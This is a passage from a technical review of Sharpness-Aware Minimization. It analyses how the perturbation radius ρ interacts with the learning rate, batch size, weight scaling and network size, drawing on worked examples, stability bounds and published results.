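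Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger radii giving sharper minima. They trained a ResNet-18 with a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.001 and values of ρ from 0.0025 to 0.5. At ρ = 0.0025 the network was flatter than the ERM baseline and generalised better. Networks trained with a larger ρ generally did better still, though the sharpest, at ρ = 0.5, was not the best. The disagreement may be partly due to their learning rate, which was ten times smaller than the lowest in Deng and Pang's grid, and to the two studies' different sharpness measures. In any case, ρ is a training setting, and the flatness of the final network has to be measured separately.

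### Tuned values and the default

Foret and colleagues tried ρ values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. For WideResNets they chose 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. For PyramidNet, a very deep, heavily regularised network, they chose 0.05. They recommend 0.05 as a default and also reported results with it throughout.

The default ρ of 0.05 usually loses little accuracy compared with a tuned ρ. When a pretrained network was fine-tuned on Aircraft, a set of aeroplane photographs, the test error was 8.15% without SAM, 7.06% with the default and 6.80% with a tuned ρ. The default gave about four fifths of the improvement achieved with tuning.

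The choice of ρ matters much more when some training labels are wrong. Foret and colleagues tested each value of ρ on CIFAR-10 with label noise. The best value was 0.1 when 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong, but 0.05 when 80% were wrong. These two values are adjacent on the grid, yet the best radius clearly outperformed its neighbours. At 80% noise, few examples have the right label, and a larger ρ may prevent the network from learning from the correct labels as well as the wrong ones.

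That table's caption labels its entries as accuracies, but they appear to be error rates. At 40% noise, the entry for ρ = 0, which is ordinary training, is about 31. Foret and colleagues' main results give ordinary training an accuracy of 68.8%, or an error rate of 31.2%. If the entries were read as accuracies, the best radii would look like the worst.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) repeated the noise test in *ASAM* with a ResNet-32, keeping SAM's ρ at 0.05 for every noise level. SAM beat ordinary training by 2.9 points at 40% noise (90.6% against 87.7%), 4.1 points at 60% and 1.6 points at 80%. Foret and colleagues found a much larger gain of 25 points at 40% noise. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Kwon and colleagues reported each run's highest test accuracy, which hides the damage ordinary training does when it later memorises the wrong labels.

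Other experiments confirm that the best radius varies between tasks. *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (2024) also found performance sensitive to ρ, and proposed learning it during training. The best ρ for accuracy may also differ from the best for other goals. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) varied ρ from 0.02 to 0.2 and measured calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, calibration error fell and then rose as ρ increased. SAM beat ordinary training on both calibration and accuracy only when ρ was fairly small.

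### The same function at two sharpnesses

Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so that its output is abx, and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. The loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1, so they compute the same function and make the same predictions on any data. But their curvatures differ. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian is

| | a | b |
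|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

and its largest eigenvalue is λmax = a² + b². That equals 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Within a radius of 0.05 the worst-case rise in loss is 0.0026 at the first setting and 0.125 at the second, almost fifty times as much. To get the same rise at both, ρ would have to be about seven times smaller at the second.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues concluded that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain generalisation. Many networks use rectifier units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights that enter such a unit by 10 and dividing those that leave it by 10 does not change the network's output. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to build networks with identical outputs at arbitrarily sharper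 minima.

For SAM, this means that ρ = 0.05 can work or fail depending on how the weights are scaled. Kwon and colleagues give an example with two weights and the loss L = |w₁ · ReLU(w₂) − 0.04|. With ρ = 0.05, SAM reaches the valley of minima from (0.2, 0.05) but fails from (0.3, 0.033). At the second point the gradient is (−0.033, −0.3), so the uphill move lowers w₂ by almost 0.05 and makes it negative. The ReLU then outputs zero, the gradient at the shifted point is zero, and the weights never move. From (0.2, 0.05), the uphill move lowers w₂ by only 0.0485, which leaves it just above zero.

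Real training does not rescale weights arbitrarily. In the example with a and b, weight decay penalises a² + b², which equals λmax, so it favours the flattest of the equivalent solutions, (1, 1). Networks of similar design also start from weights of similar size. These two facts probably explain why one default ρ works for so many image classifiers, but they give no reason to expect the same value to work with a different training setup.

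### Adaptive SAM

Kwon and colleagues' solution, Adaptive SAM, measures each weight's change relative to that weight's size. Where SAM limits the length of ε to ρ, Adaptive SAM first divides each entry of ε by the size of its weight, so the condition becomes

(ε₁/w₁)² + (ε₂/w₂)² + … ≤ ρ²

The ball becomes an ellipsoid that is long in the directions of large weights and short in the directions of small weights. At (10, 0.1) with ρ = 0.05, a may change by up to 0.5 and b by up to 0.005. The worst-case rise in loss is 0.0026, the same as at (1, 1). In the ReLU example, the uphill step shrinks both weights by the same fraction, ρ/√2, so w₂ stays positive for any ρ below √2.

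To compute the perturbation, let T be the operation that multiplies each entry of a vector by the size of the corresponding weight. The one-step approximation becomes

ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Kwon and colleagues add 0.01 to each weight's size for stability, and found no benefit from rescaling the biases, the constants that a network adds to its signals. The invariance is therefore incomplete in practice. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, call the method partly scale-invariant, and *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) calls its invariance approximate.

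Values of ρ for SAM and Adaptive SAM are not directly comparable, because SAM's ρ is an absolute distance and Adaptive SAM's is relative to the size of the weights. If every weight had size 0.1, Adaptive SAM with ρ = 0.5 would move the weights about as far as SAM with ρ = 0.05. Real weights vary in size, and Deng and Pang show that the equivalent SAM radius, measured along the gradient, is ρ‖Tg‖/‖g‖. This radius changes at every step, so no fixed factor converts one method's ρ into the other's.

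| Task | ρ, SAM | ρ, Adaptive SAM | Ordinary training | SAM | Adaptive SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.05 | 0.5 | 96.34 | 96.98 | 97.28 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.1 | 1.0 | 81.56 | 83.42 | 83.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 75.79 | 76.39 | 76.63 |
| German–English translation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 34.86 | 34.78 | 35.02 |

The image scores from Kwon and colleagues are accuracies in per cent. For these, ordinary training had twice as many epochs. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Adaptive SAM scores highest in every row, but beats SAM by only 0.2 to 0.3. On CIFAR, Kwon and colleagues searched for a good ρ for Adaptive SAM in their own set-up but took SAM's values from Foret and colleagues, which favours Adaptive SAM.

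Their better evidence is that removing the arbitrary scale made sharpness a much stronger predictor of generalisation in their experiments. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), then ranked them by sharpness and by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training loss. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for the rescaled version.

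### Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation, also allow weights to change scale without changing the network's output. Such a layer rescales its input to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so doubling the weights just before it leaves its output the same. A perturbation of length ρ then has the effect that one of length ρ/2 had before. As these weights grow or shrink during training, the effective radius changes even though ρ is constant.

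The γ and β values typically make up only about 0.1% of a network's trainable parameters, but they have a large effect on SAM. Müller and colleagues perturbed only these values in the uphill step and still updated all the weights in the downhill step. The table gives test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100. ViT-T and ViT-S are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Ordinary training | SAM on all weights | SAM on normalisation layers only |
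|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 72.82 | 75.07 | 75.58 |
| WideResNet | 80.71 | 83.11 | 84.19 |
| ViT-T | 63.79 | 64.70 | 69.84 |
| ViT-S | 64.37 | 66.58 | 69.13 |

The advantage doesn't always hold. With stronger image augmentation, ResNet-56 did slightly better when SAM perturbed all its weights, and on ImageNet the best result came from a variant that perturbs all the weights, with a separate scale for each layer. Perturbing other small subsets of the weights did not work as well at this extreme.

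Müller and colleagues also tried the reverse, leaving the normalisation layers out of the uphill move. Accuracy held up for most variants of SAM, but the best ρ became larger. Accuracy fell significantly for variants that rescale the perturbation weight by weight, as Adaptive SAM does. A ρ tuned for one choice of perturbed layers therefore doesn't carry over to another, even in the same network.

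### Larger networks

Shin and colleagues varied the width of networks, searched for the best ρ at each size, and found that it tended to rise with the number of weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best value was 0.01 for the smallest version and 0.2 for the three largest. They saw the same trend in other kinds of model.

Part of the explanation is that a move of length ρ spread over d weights changes each one by about ρ/√d. With ρ = 0.05, that is 0.0005 per weight in a network of 10,000 weights, but only 0.00001 in one of 25 million. A network with 100 times as many weights would need a ρ ten times larger to keep the change per weight constant. Shin and colleagues add that larger networks have smoother losses, so the gradient changes less over a given distance and SAM needs a longer move to have the same effect.

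This reasoning explains the direction of the trend but can't give a value for ρ. The perturbation follows the gradient, which isn't spread evenly over the weights, and Kwon and colleagues' ResNet-50 benefited from ρ = 0.05 on ImageNet even though it has 25 million weights.

SAM's advantage also grew with model size in all eight of Shin and colleagues' test cases, which included image, language, chemistry and game-playing models. The smallest models gained little or nothing from SAM. They attribute this to small models having few ways to fit their data, which leaves SAM little choice between flat and sharp solutions. The benefit stopped growing with size when they removed weight decay or early stopping, so a large network still needs other protection against overfitting.

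In very wide networks, those with many units per layer, tuning a single ρ may not be enough to make SAM perturb every layer effectively. SAM divides the gradient by its length over the whole network, so the size of each layer's perturbation is proportional to the length of that layer's gradient. Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *μP²*, found that as width grows towards infinity, standard SAM effectively perturbs only the last layer, even with the best hyperparameters. They argue that the perturbation has to be scaled layer by layer. Haas's doctoral thesis compares the possible ways to scale initial weights, learning rates and radii with width, and identifies a unique stable scheme in which SAM effectively perturbs every layer.

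## How do ρ, the learning rate and the batch size affect one another?

The best ρ depends on the learning rate η and the batch size b as well as the network. Close to a minimum, ρ and η act largely through their product, so raising one can partly substitute for raising the other. The theories disagree about how much a change in one makes up for a change in the other, and there is little direct evidence on the best combination because most experiments chose η first and then ρ.

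### The extra push in each step

Multiplying SAM's approximate gradient, g + ρHg/‖g‖, by the learning rate gives the change in the weights:

change ≈ −ηg − ηρHg/‖g‖

The first term is the ordinary step. The second is SAM's extra push, which is proportional to ηρ and strongest in steep directions. Doubling ρ and halving η therefore leaves that push unchanged but halves the ordinary step.

Because of the division by ‖g‖, the push depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, so it doesn't shrink as the gradient does. If g points along a direction of curvature λ, the ordinary step has length η‖g‖ and the push has length ηρλ. The ratio of the push to the ordinary step is ρλ/‖g‖, which doesn't depend on η. With λ = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the push is a tenth as long as the ordinary step when ‖g‖ = 5, equally long when ‖g‖ = 0.5, and ten times as long when ‖g‖ = 0.05.

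So a radius that barely matters early in training can dominate near the end. This may partly explain why SAM still helped when Andriushchenko and Flammarion used it only for the last tenth of a run. In mini-batch training, g is the gradient of a single batch, and noise usually keeps it from shrinking as far as the full gradient does, so the change over a real run is probably smaller than in these figures.

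### Bouncing across the valley

The extra push keeps SAM jumping back and forth across the bottom of a bowl, as the worked example showed. To find the size of the jumps for any settings, take a single weight w with loss L = ½λw², whose gradient is λw. From w = a, the uphill move goes to a + ρ, where the gradient is λ(a + ρ), and the update takes the weight to a − ηλ(a + ρ). SAM repeats itself if this new weight is −a, the mirror image of the old one:

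a − ηλ(a + ρ) = −a, so a = ηλρ/(2 − ηλ)

A weight that starts slightly off this cycle, at a + d, lands at −a + (1 − ηλ)d. The error d shrinks at each step as long as ηλ is between 0 and 2, so SAM ends up bouncing between a and −a from almost any starting point. The table gives the size of the bounce for λ = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the values from the earlier worked example.

| η | ηλ | Bounce distance a | Loss that remains, ½λa² |
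|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0026 | 0.00003 |

Halving ρ always halves the bounce. Halving η does the same when ηλ is small, but has a stronger effect when ηλ is close to 1. In that case, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the bounce to a third and the remaining loss to a ninth. Training schedules usually lower η towards zero by the end, so SAM can settle close to the valley floor even if ρ stays constant.

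A real network has many weights, so it could in principle bounce in many directions at once. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Bartlett, Long and Bousquet, 2022) proves that on a bowl with one steepest direction, it ends up bouncing only in that direction from almost every random start, provided η is below 1/(2λmax). Movement along a direction of curvature λ grows while ‖g‖ is below ηρλ²/(2 − ηλ) and shrinks while ‖g‖ is above it. This threshold is highest for the steepest direction, so once ‖g‖ settles there, movement in every other direction dies out. Wen and colleagues proved convergence to the same bounce for learning rates up to 1/λmax.

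The bounce comes from SAM's algorithm, not its objective. Bartlett and colleagues point out that on a bowl-shaped loss, the worst-case loss nearby is lowest at the bottom, so an exact solver for the objective would stop there.

### The drift towards flatter ground

Bouncing across a valley can help when the walls are steeper in some places than in others. Suppose x measures the position across the valley, z the position along it, and the loss is L = ½λ(z)x². The slope along the valley is then ½λ′(z)x², where λ′(z) is the rate at which the curvature changes with z. On the valley floor x is zero, so this slope is also zero, and the gradient does not move ordinary training along the floor once it gets there.

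SAM measures the gradient away from the floor, at a distance a + ρ = 2ρ/(2 − ηλ). Each step therefore changes z by

−η × ½λ′(z)(a + ρ)² = −2ηρ²λ′(z)/(2 − ηλ)²

The minus sign means that z moves towards smaller curvature. Because the distance is squared, the drift has the same direction on both sides of the valley, so it adds up over many bounces.

The push across the valley scales with ηρ, but the drift along it scales with ηρ². Doubling ρ makes the drift four times as fast. Doubling η doubles the drift's speed when ηλ is small and more than doubles it near the top of the usable range. For example, going from ηλ = 0.5 to ηλ = 1 multiplies the speed by 4.5.

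Bartlett and colleagues proved that a term of exactly this size, pointing down the gradient of λmax, appears in SAM's update for any sufficiently smooth loss when the weights are at the bounce points of a minimum. Apart from the bounce and this drift, the rest of the update is small if the third derivative of the loss changes slowly. They also simulated a two-weight loss with its minimum at the origin. Moving away from the origin along the second weight raises this loss a little but makes the valley flatter. From a nearby start, gradient descent went straight to the minimum, while SAM drifted to flatter points with a higher loss. Gradient descent with random noise of a similar size visited both sharp and flat points without a steady drift.

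Wen and colleagues analysed the whole training path of full-batch SAM, which computes both gradients on the entire training set. Assuming that the minima form a connected surface, they found two phases. SAM first behaves like ordinary training and comes within a distance of order ηρ of the minima, which takes on the order of ln(1/ρ)/η steps. It then moves along the surface towards lower λmax, which takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps.

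With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, these two formulas give 30 and 4,000 steps. On CIFAR with batches of 128, an epoch has 391 steps, so the second phase would take about ten epochs. With ρ = 0.01 it would take 100,000 steps, or about 256 epochs, which is longer than many complete training runs. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem leaves out constants that depend on the network, but they suggest why a very small ρ does almost nothing in a run of normal length.

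The same estimate can be applied to the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, who found sharper minima at larger radii. With their small η of 0.001, the drift at ρ = 0.05 would need 400,000 steps, roughly 2,000 epochs, so it could hardly have flattened their minima. Slow drift doesn't explain their sharpest networks, though, because at ρ = 0.5 the estimate falls to 4,000 steps, or about 20 epochs. Those networks should have had time to drift if the theory applied to them.

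Wen and colleagues' theorem requires both η ln(1/ρ) and ρ/η to be small. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 they are 0.3 and 0.5, and ρ/η grows as the schedule lowers η, so common settings are at or beyond the limit of what the theorem covers. The proof also covers only batches containing the full training set or a single example. Wen and colleagues left open the case of batch sizes in between, where each batch has its own steepest direction and no set of weights can line up with all of them.

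### How steep a valley can SAM stay in?

Training is also stable only if the curvature λ is low enough. In the single-weight bowl, ordinary gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. The loss falls if this factor is between −1 and 1, which means λ < 2/η. In steeper bowls, each step overshoots the minimum and lands higher up the opposite wall.

For SAM the factor is 1 − ηλ(1 + ρ/|w|). Since ‖g‖ = λ|w|, we can replace ρ/|w| with ρλ/‖g‖, the ratio of the extra push to the ordinary step. The loss stops falling when

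ηλ(1 + ρλ/‖g‖) = 2

and solving this for λ gives the steepest curvature at which SAM still makes progress:

λ = (‖g‖/2ρ) × (√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖g‖)) − 1)

With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and ‖g‖ = 1, the limit is 12.4, against 20 for gradient descent. Long and Bartlett (2023) derived this formula in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* for bowls with any number of weights. A step always lowers the loss when the curvature is below the limit, but above it a step raises the loss if the gradient points along the steepest direction. The table shows how the limit changes with ‖g‖, η and ρ.

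| ‖g‖ | Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | SAM, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 | SAM, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 | SAM, η = 0.2, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 18.3 | 17.1 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

When the gradient is large, doubling η nearly halves the limit and doubling ρ makes little difference. When the gradient is small, the limit is close to √(2‖g‖/(ηρ)), so doubling either η or ρ lowers it by about 30%.

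The stability limit and the bounce come from the same equation, solved for the curvature in the first case and for the distance from the minimum in the second. During the bounce, the loss stays the same from one step to the next, so SAM is exactly at the limit. For λ = 10, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the bounce distance is 0.05 and the gradient there is 0.5, so the formula gives a limit of 10, equal to the bowl's curvature.

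In real networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set, λmax tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, a regime called the edge of stability. Long and Bartlett tested whether, with SAM, λmax hovers at SAM's own, lower limit. They trained a fully connected network on the MNIST handwritten digits and a small convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, both using the full training set at each step, and a small transformer on the text of Shakespeare in batches of 128. For each network they tried several learning rates and set ρ to 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

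λmax followed SAM's limit closely in many of these runs. On MNIST, SAM with ρ = 0.1 ended with a curvature about ten times lower than gradient descent, and on CIFAR-10 the curvature was orders of magnitude below 2/η. The training loss was similar or, at the larger learning rates on CIFAR-10, better. SAM also reached its limit at learning rates where gradient descent stayed below 2/η. In the language model the agreement was rougher, because they had to estimate the curvature from batches.

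The limit on λmax falls as the gradient shrinks, and λmax fell with it while the loss was still fairly high. The theories of Bartlett and colleagues and of Wen and colleagues describe drift only near a minimum, so they don't cover this early effect.

Long and Bartlett ran each combination once, dropped the runs that diverged, and reported curvature and training loss but no test accuracy. The match is also less surprising than it looks, because the formula contains the measured ‖g‖ and any network that bounces across its steepest direction will satisfy it approximately. The experiments are good evidence that real networks bounce this way, but they give no reason to prefer one pair of settings over another.

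### What batch size adds

In mini-batch training every batch has its own loss surface, so the 2/η rule for the full training set no longer applies directly. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that, in ordinary mini-batch training, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η. λmax is generally smaller than this average, so it stays below 2/η. This fits the long-standing observation that small batches and large learning rates lead to flatter minima. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) adds that the loss can oscillate in mini-batch training for other reasons, so oscillation alone doesn't prove that training has reached a stability limit.

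The upper limit on λmax that Deng and Pang derived for SAM combines all three settings. Mini-batch SAM can remain near a minimum only if

λmax ≤ (bΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

where Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the full-batch gradient during training. They call such a minimum linearly stable, meaning that the expected loss stays bounded when SAM starts close to it.

The cube root follows from their formula for gradient noise. Near a perfect fit, the noise in a batch gradient along the steepest direction has a variance of about 2Lλ/b in ordinary training. The uphill move multiplies this by (1 + ρλ/‖g‖)², the square of the factor in the stability limit. A step with learning rate η turns a noise variance V into an expected rise in loss of ½λη²V. If that rise exceeds the current loss L, the loss grows from step to step. Expanding the square and keeping only its middle term, 2ρλ/‖g‖, gives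 the condition 2ρη²λ³/(b‖g‖) ≤ 1, which is the cube-root bound on λ.

The effect of each setting, with Γ held constant, is as follows.

| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Double ρ | falls by 21% |
| Double η | falls by 37% |
| Halve b | falls by 21% |
| Double ρ and b together | no change |
| Double η and b together | falls by 21% |

The proof assumes squared loss, a near-perfect fit, a small ρ, and a network output that changes linearly with the weights close to the minimum. It also assumes that the full-batch gradient is negligible compared with the gradients of single examples, and that the size of an example's loss is nearly unrelated to the gradient of the network's output on that example. Γ is the hardest term to account for, because changing ρ, η or b also changes the gradients that training produces. The percentages in the table are calculated from the formula and may not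 match a real run.

The bound is also loose. With b = 128, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and Γ = 1, it is about 50, roughly four times the limit of 12.4 that Long and Bartlett's formula gives for the full training set. So it is more useful for showing how the settings trade off than for predicting curvature.

### The 900 networks

Deng and Pang tested the bound on the 900 CIFAR-100 networks described earlier, which were each trained for 200 epochs with batch sizes from 32 to 512 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2. They measured λmax at each network's checkpoint with the highest test accuracy.

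The negative rank correlations between ρ and λmax agree with the direction of the bound, but they don't test its cube-root form, because any decreasing curve could produce them.

Deng and Pang then pooled all the settings for each architecture and correlated the formula's value, (b/(2ρη²))^(1/3), with the highest test accuracy. The rank correlation was +0.905 for ResNet-18 and +0.907 for VGG-19.

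Larger values of the formula went with higher accuracy. A larger value is a looser bound, which permits sharper minima, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if flatter minima were better. Deng and Pang had suggested that a tighter bound may favour generalisation, which would make the correlation negative. They describe the result as a strong association and don't explain why it is positive.

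The settings themselves may explain the positive correlation between the formula and accuracy. Across this grid, η alone can change the formula by a factor of about 7, while b can change it by about 2.5, so the formula partly ranks the networks by learning rate. Large ρ also lowers the formula, and accuracy fell in this study when ρ became too large. If the networks with the largest combinations of η and ρ trained poorly, they would have both the lowest formula values and the lowest accuracy, and the correlation would be positive regardless of how flatness affects accuracy. Deng and Pang note that the pooled analysis can't isolate any single setting. It also relates accuracy to the formula rather than to the measured λmax, so it tests flatness only indirectly.

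A narrower comparison in the same paper, which changed only the method, showed the more familiar pattern of flatness and accuracy improving together. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM lowered λmax from 291 to 167 and raised accuracy from 79.89% to 81.08%. The pooled result suggests that the two don't always improve together when η, b and ρ all vary.

### Large batches weaken SAM

The bound implies that smaller batches lead SAM to flatter minima. *Convergence of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms using Increasing Batch Size* (2024) compared batch sizes with η fixed at 0.1 and ρ between 0 and 0.05. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, batches of 256 gave lower test accuracy than batches of 16 at the same ρ. Starting at 16 and raising the batch size in stages to 256 kept most of the benefit of small batches while reducing the computation needed for training.

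The paper concludes that SAM becomes less effective as batches grow, but its experiments don't rule out other explanations. With 50,000 training images, an epoch has 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16 and 195 at 256. Because η stayed the same, the large-batch networks moved less in total and had far fewer steps to drift towards flatter minima. Ordinary training also tends to generalise worse with large batches, so part of the gap is not due to SAM. A better test would retune η and ρ for each batch size.

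Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the damage from large batches can outweigh the benefit of flatness. They compared SAM with batches of 1,024 against ordinary training with batches of 128, using networks that all fitted the training data perfectly. The SAM networks were flatter, as measured by sharpness on groups of 128 examples, but they had more test errors:

| | Ordinary training, batch 128 | SAM, batch 1,024 |
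|---|---|---|
| Test error, CIFAR-10 | 6.17% | 6.80% |
| Test error, CIFAR-100 | 25.06% | 28.31% |

Sharpness was measured at several radii, and no radius ranked all the networks in order of test error. But among networks trained with the same batch size, the flatter ones generalised better. So sharpness can be a fair guide for comparing two methods at one batch size, but misleading when the batch size also changes.

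Large batches do less harm if SAM computes its uphill move on small groups within each batch, as in m-sharpness. This is how Foret and colleagues still got large gains on ImageNet with batches of 4,096. Deng and Pang's formula doesn't apply directly to this kind of training, because its b controls both the noise in the update and the number of examples behind the uphill move.

### Tuning ρ and η together

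Most published values of ρ were found by tuning η for ordinary training first and then tuning ρ, as Foret and colleagues did on CIFAR. On ImageNet, they used η = 1.0 and chose ρ = 0.05 with a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs, then kept that radius for deeper networks and longer runs. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022), which proposes a variant of SAM, followed the same order, searching radii from 0.01 to 0.05 for ResNets and from 0.1 to 0.6 for vision transformers.

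This order is a conservative test of SAM because it uses the η that works best for ordinary training. SAM's gain could be larger with an η chosen for SAM. The order also means that the popular default ρ of 0.05 is best only at learning rates that suited ordinary training. Chen and Zhou tuned for SAM instead, so the size of the reported gain depends partly on which method the researchers tuned first.

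The theory gives no single rule for converting ρ when η changes. Suppose we halve η and want to raise ρ to compensate:

- To keep the push across the valley the same, ρ has to double, because the push scales with ηρ. The stability limit at small gradients gives the same answer.
- To keep the speed of the drift the same, ρ has to rise by about 41%, because the drift scales with ηρ² when ηλ is small.
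- To keep Deng and Pang's bound the same, ρ has to be four times as large, because the bound depends on ρη².

These answers differ by almost a factor of three, and each theory holds only close to a minimum. A larger ρ also eventually hurts the fit, so curvature isn't the only thing to preserve. A practical course is to search over ρ again whenever η or b changes by a factor of two or more.

Few experiments search the learning rate and ρ together. *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) did this for its SAM baseline, using a batch size of 64, learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and ρ from 0.05 to 15. The best ρ was between 0.05 and 0.1, at the low end of that range. This gives some support to the common default, but the best pair alone doesn't show how quickly accuracy drops as the learning rate and ρ move away from it, or whether changing one can make up for changing the other.

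Deng and Pang's grid is the largest joint search, with 450 settings for each network. It could show which of the three exchange rates is closest to the truth if we found the radius with the highest accuracy for each learning rate and batch size and saw how that radius changes. Their correlations don't answer this, because each one either tracks λmax at a fixed η and b or pools accuracy over all settings. The comparison would also need a separate validation set, because they recorded the highest test accuracy of each run, which favours settings whose accuracy fluctuates most.

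Within a single training run, the learning rate η usually falls while ρ stays constant. *Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) argues that ρ should change with η, and uses both to derive an upper bound on the error on new data. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion got worse results when they lowered ρ along with η.

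## Can ρ be set by a rule, and what data should choose it?

Most researchers choose ρ by training with a handful of values and keeping the best one. A rule could avoid this search, or give better results by changing ρ during training. Published schedules and adaptive rules usually beat SAM with a constant ρ, but mostly by less than a percentage point, and part of that gain may arise because the constant was poorly chosen. The search is harder when the network has to work in a domain absent from training, because no images from that domain are available for comparing values of ρ.

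### Should ρ fall with the learning rate?

The simplest schedule lowers ρ along with the learning rate η. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, it raised test error. They divided both ρ and η by ten halfway through training and again after three quarters of it.

*Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* also ties ρ to η, but more gently:

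ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min) × (η − η_min) / (η_max − η_min)

The schedule is part of Surrogate Gap SAM, which also adds a move to each step. This move goes uphill along the part of the ordinary gradient that is perpendicular to the SAM gradient. To first order, it raises the loss at w without changing the highest loss nearby, so it shrinks the surrogate gap, which is another name for the worst-case rise in loss.

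The paper tested the schedule and the extra move separately on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Ordinary training reached 72.0% accuracy.

| | Constant ρ | Decaying ρ |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| SAM with the extra move | 76.2 | 76.8 |

Decay made no difference to plain SAM but added 0.6 points when combined with the extra move. The paper's main results list SAM at 73.6% for the same network, 2.2 points below the 75.8% here. Measured against the higher figure, the method's reported gain over SAM falls from 3.2 points to 1.0.

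So neither experiment found that decay improves plain SAM. They differ on whether it does harm, probably because their schedules have different shapes. If ρ starts at 0.1, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's schedule cuts it to 0.01 for the third quarter of training and 0.001 for the last. SAM is then almost the same as ordinary training in the period when, according to their switching experiments, it matters most. The published settings for ViT-B/32 lower ρ from 0.6 to 0.1, and it is still about 0.35 when the learning rate has halved. For ResNets, ρ only falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The two studies also used different networks, datasets and optimisers, so the schedule may not be the only cause.

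The idea of decaying ρ came from convergence proofs. In the proof for Surrogate Gap SAM, ρ shrinks in proportion to η. For the version of SAM that skips the division by ‖g‖, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved convergence with ρ shrinking only as √η, so a hundredfold drop in η requires only a tenfold drop in ρ. Both theorems concern how training reaches a point with a small gradient, and they don't predict accuracy on new data.

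### SAM for the last few epochs

Another schedule sets ρ to zero for most of the run and switches SAM on near the end. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the switching point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ρ fixed at 0.05 once SAM was on. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs of a 200-epoch run gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout, and λmax fell to about the same level. A network trained with SAM for the first 80% of the run and ordinary training for the rest did clearly worse than one trained with SAM throughout.

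The saving is large. Five epochs of SAM after 195 ordinary ones cost as much as 205 ordinary epochs, against 400 for SAM throughout.

However, Zhou and colleagues removed the last scheduled learning-rate drop in this experiment, because the learning rate itself affects sharpness and would have confounded the comparison. The WideResNet therefore finished at η = 0.004, five times the value in the standard recipe. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept their drops, so η was 0.001 when they switched to SAM for the last tenth of training. Their best ρ was then 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.1 in most of their other experiments. Since 0.4 was the largest value they tried, the optimum there may be higher. Anyone who uses SAM only at the end of training should therefore search for ρ again.

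The slow drift along the valley floor described earlier is too slow to explain such a quick effect. At η = 0.004 and ρ = 0.05 it needs on the order of 100,000 steps, or perhaps 10,000 if the optimiser uses momentum, which adds past gradients to each step. Five epochs with batches of 128 contain about 2,000. Zhou and colleagues propose a faster mechanism, based on which minima SAM can stay in. Let S be the square root of the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues, b the batch size, and κ a number for how strongly gradient noise points along steep directions. A minimum can hold SAM only if

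S²(1 + κρ²S²/b) ≤ b/(κη²)

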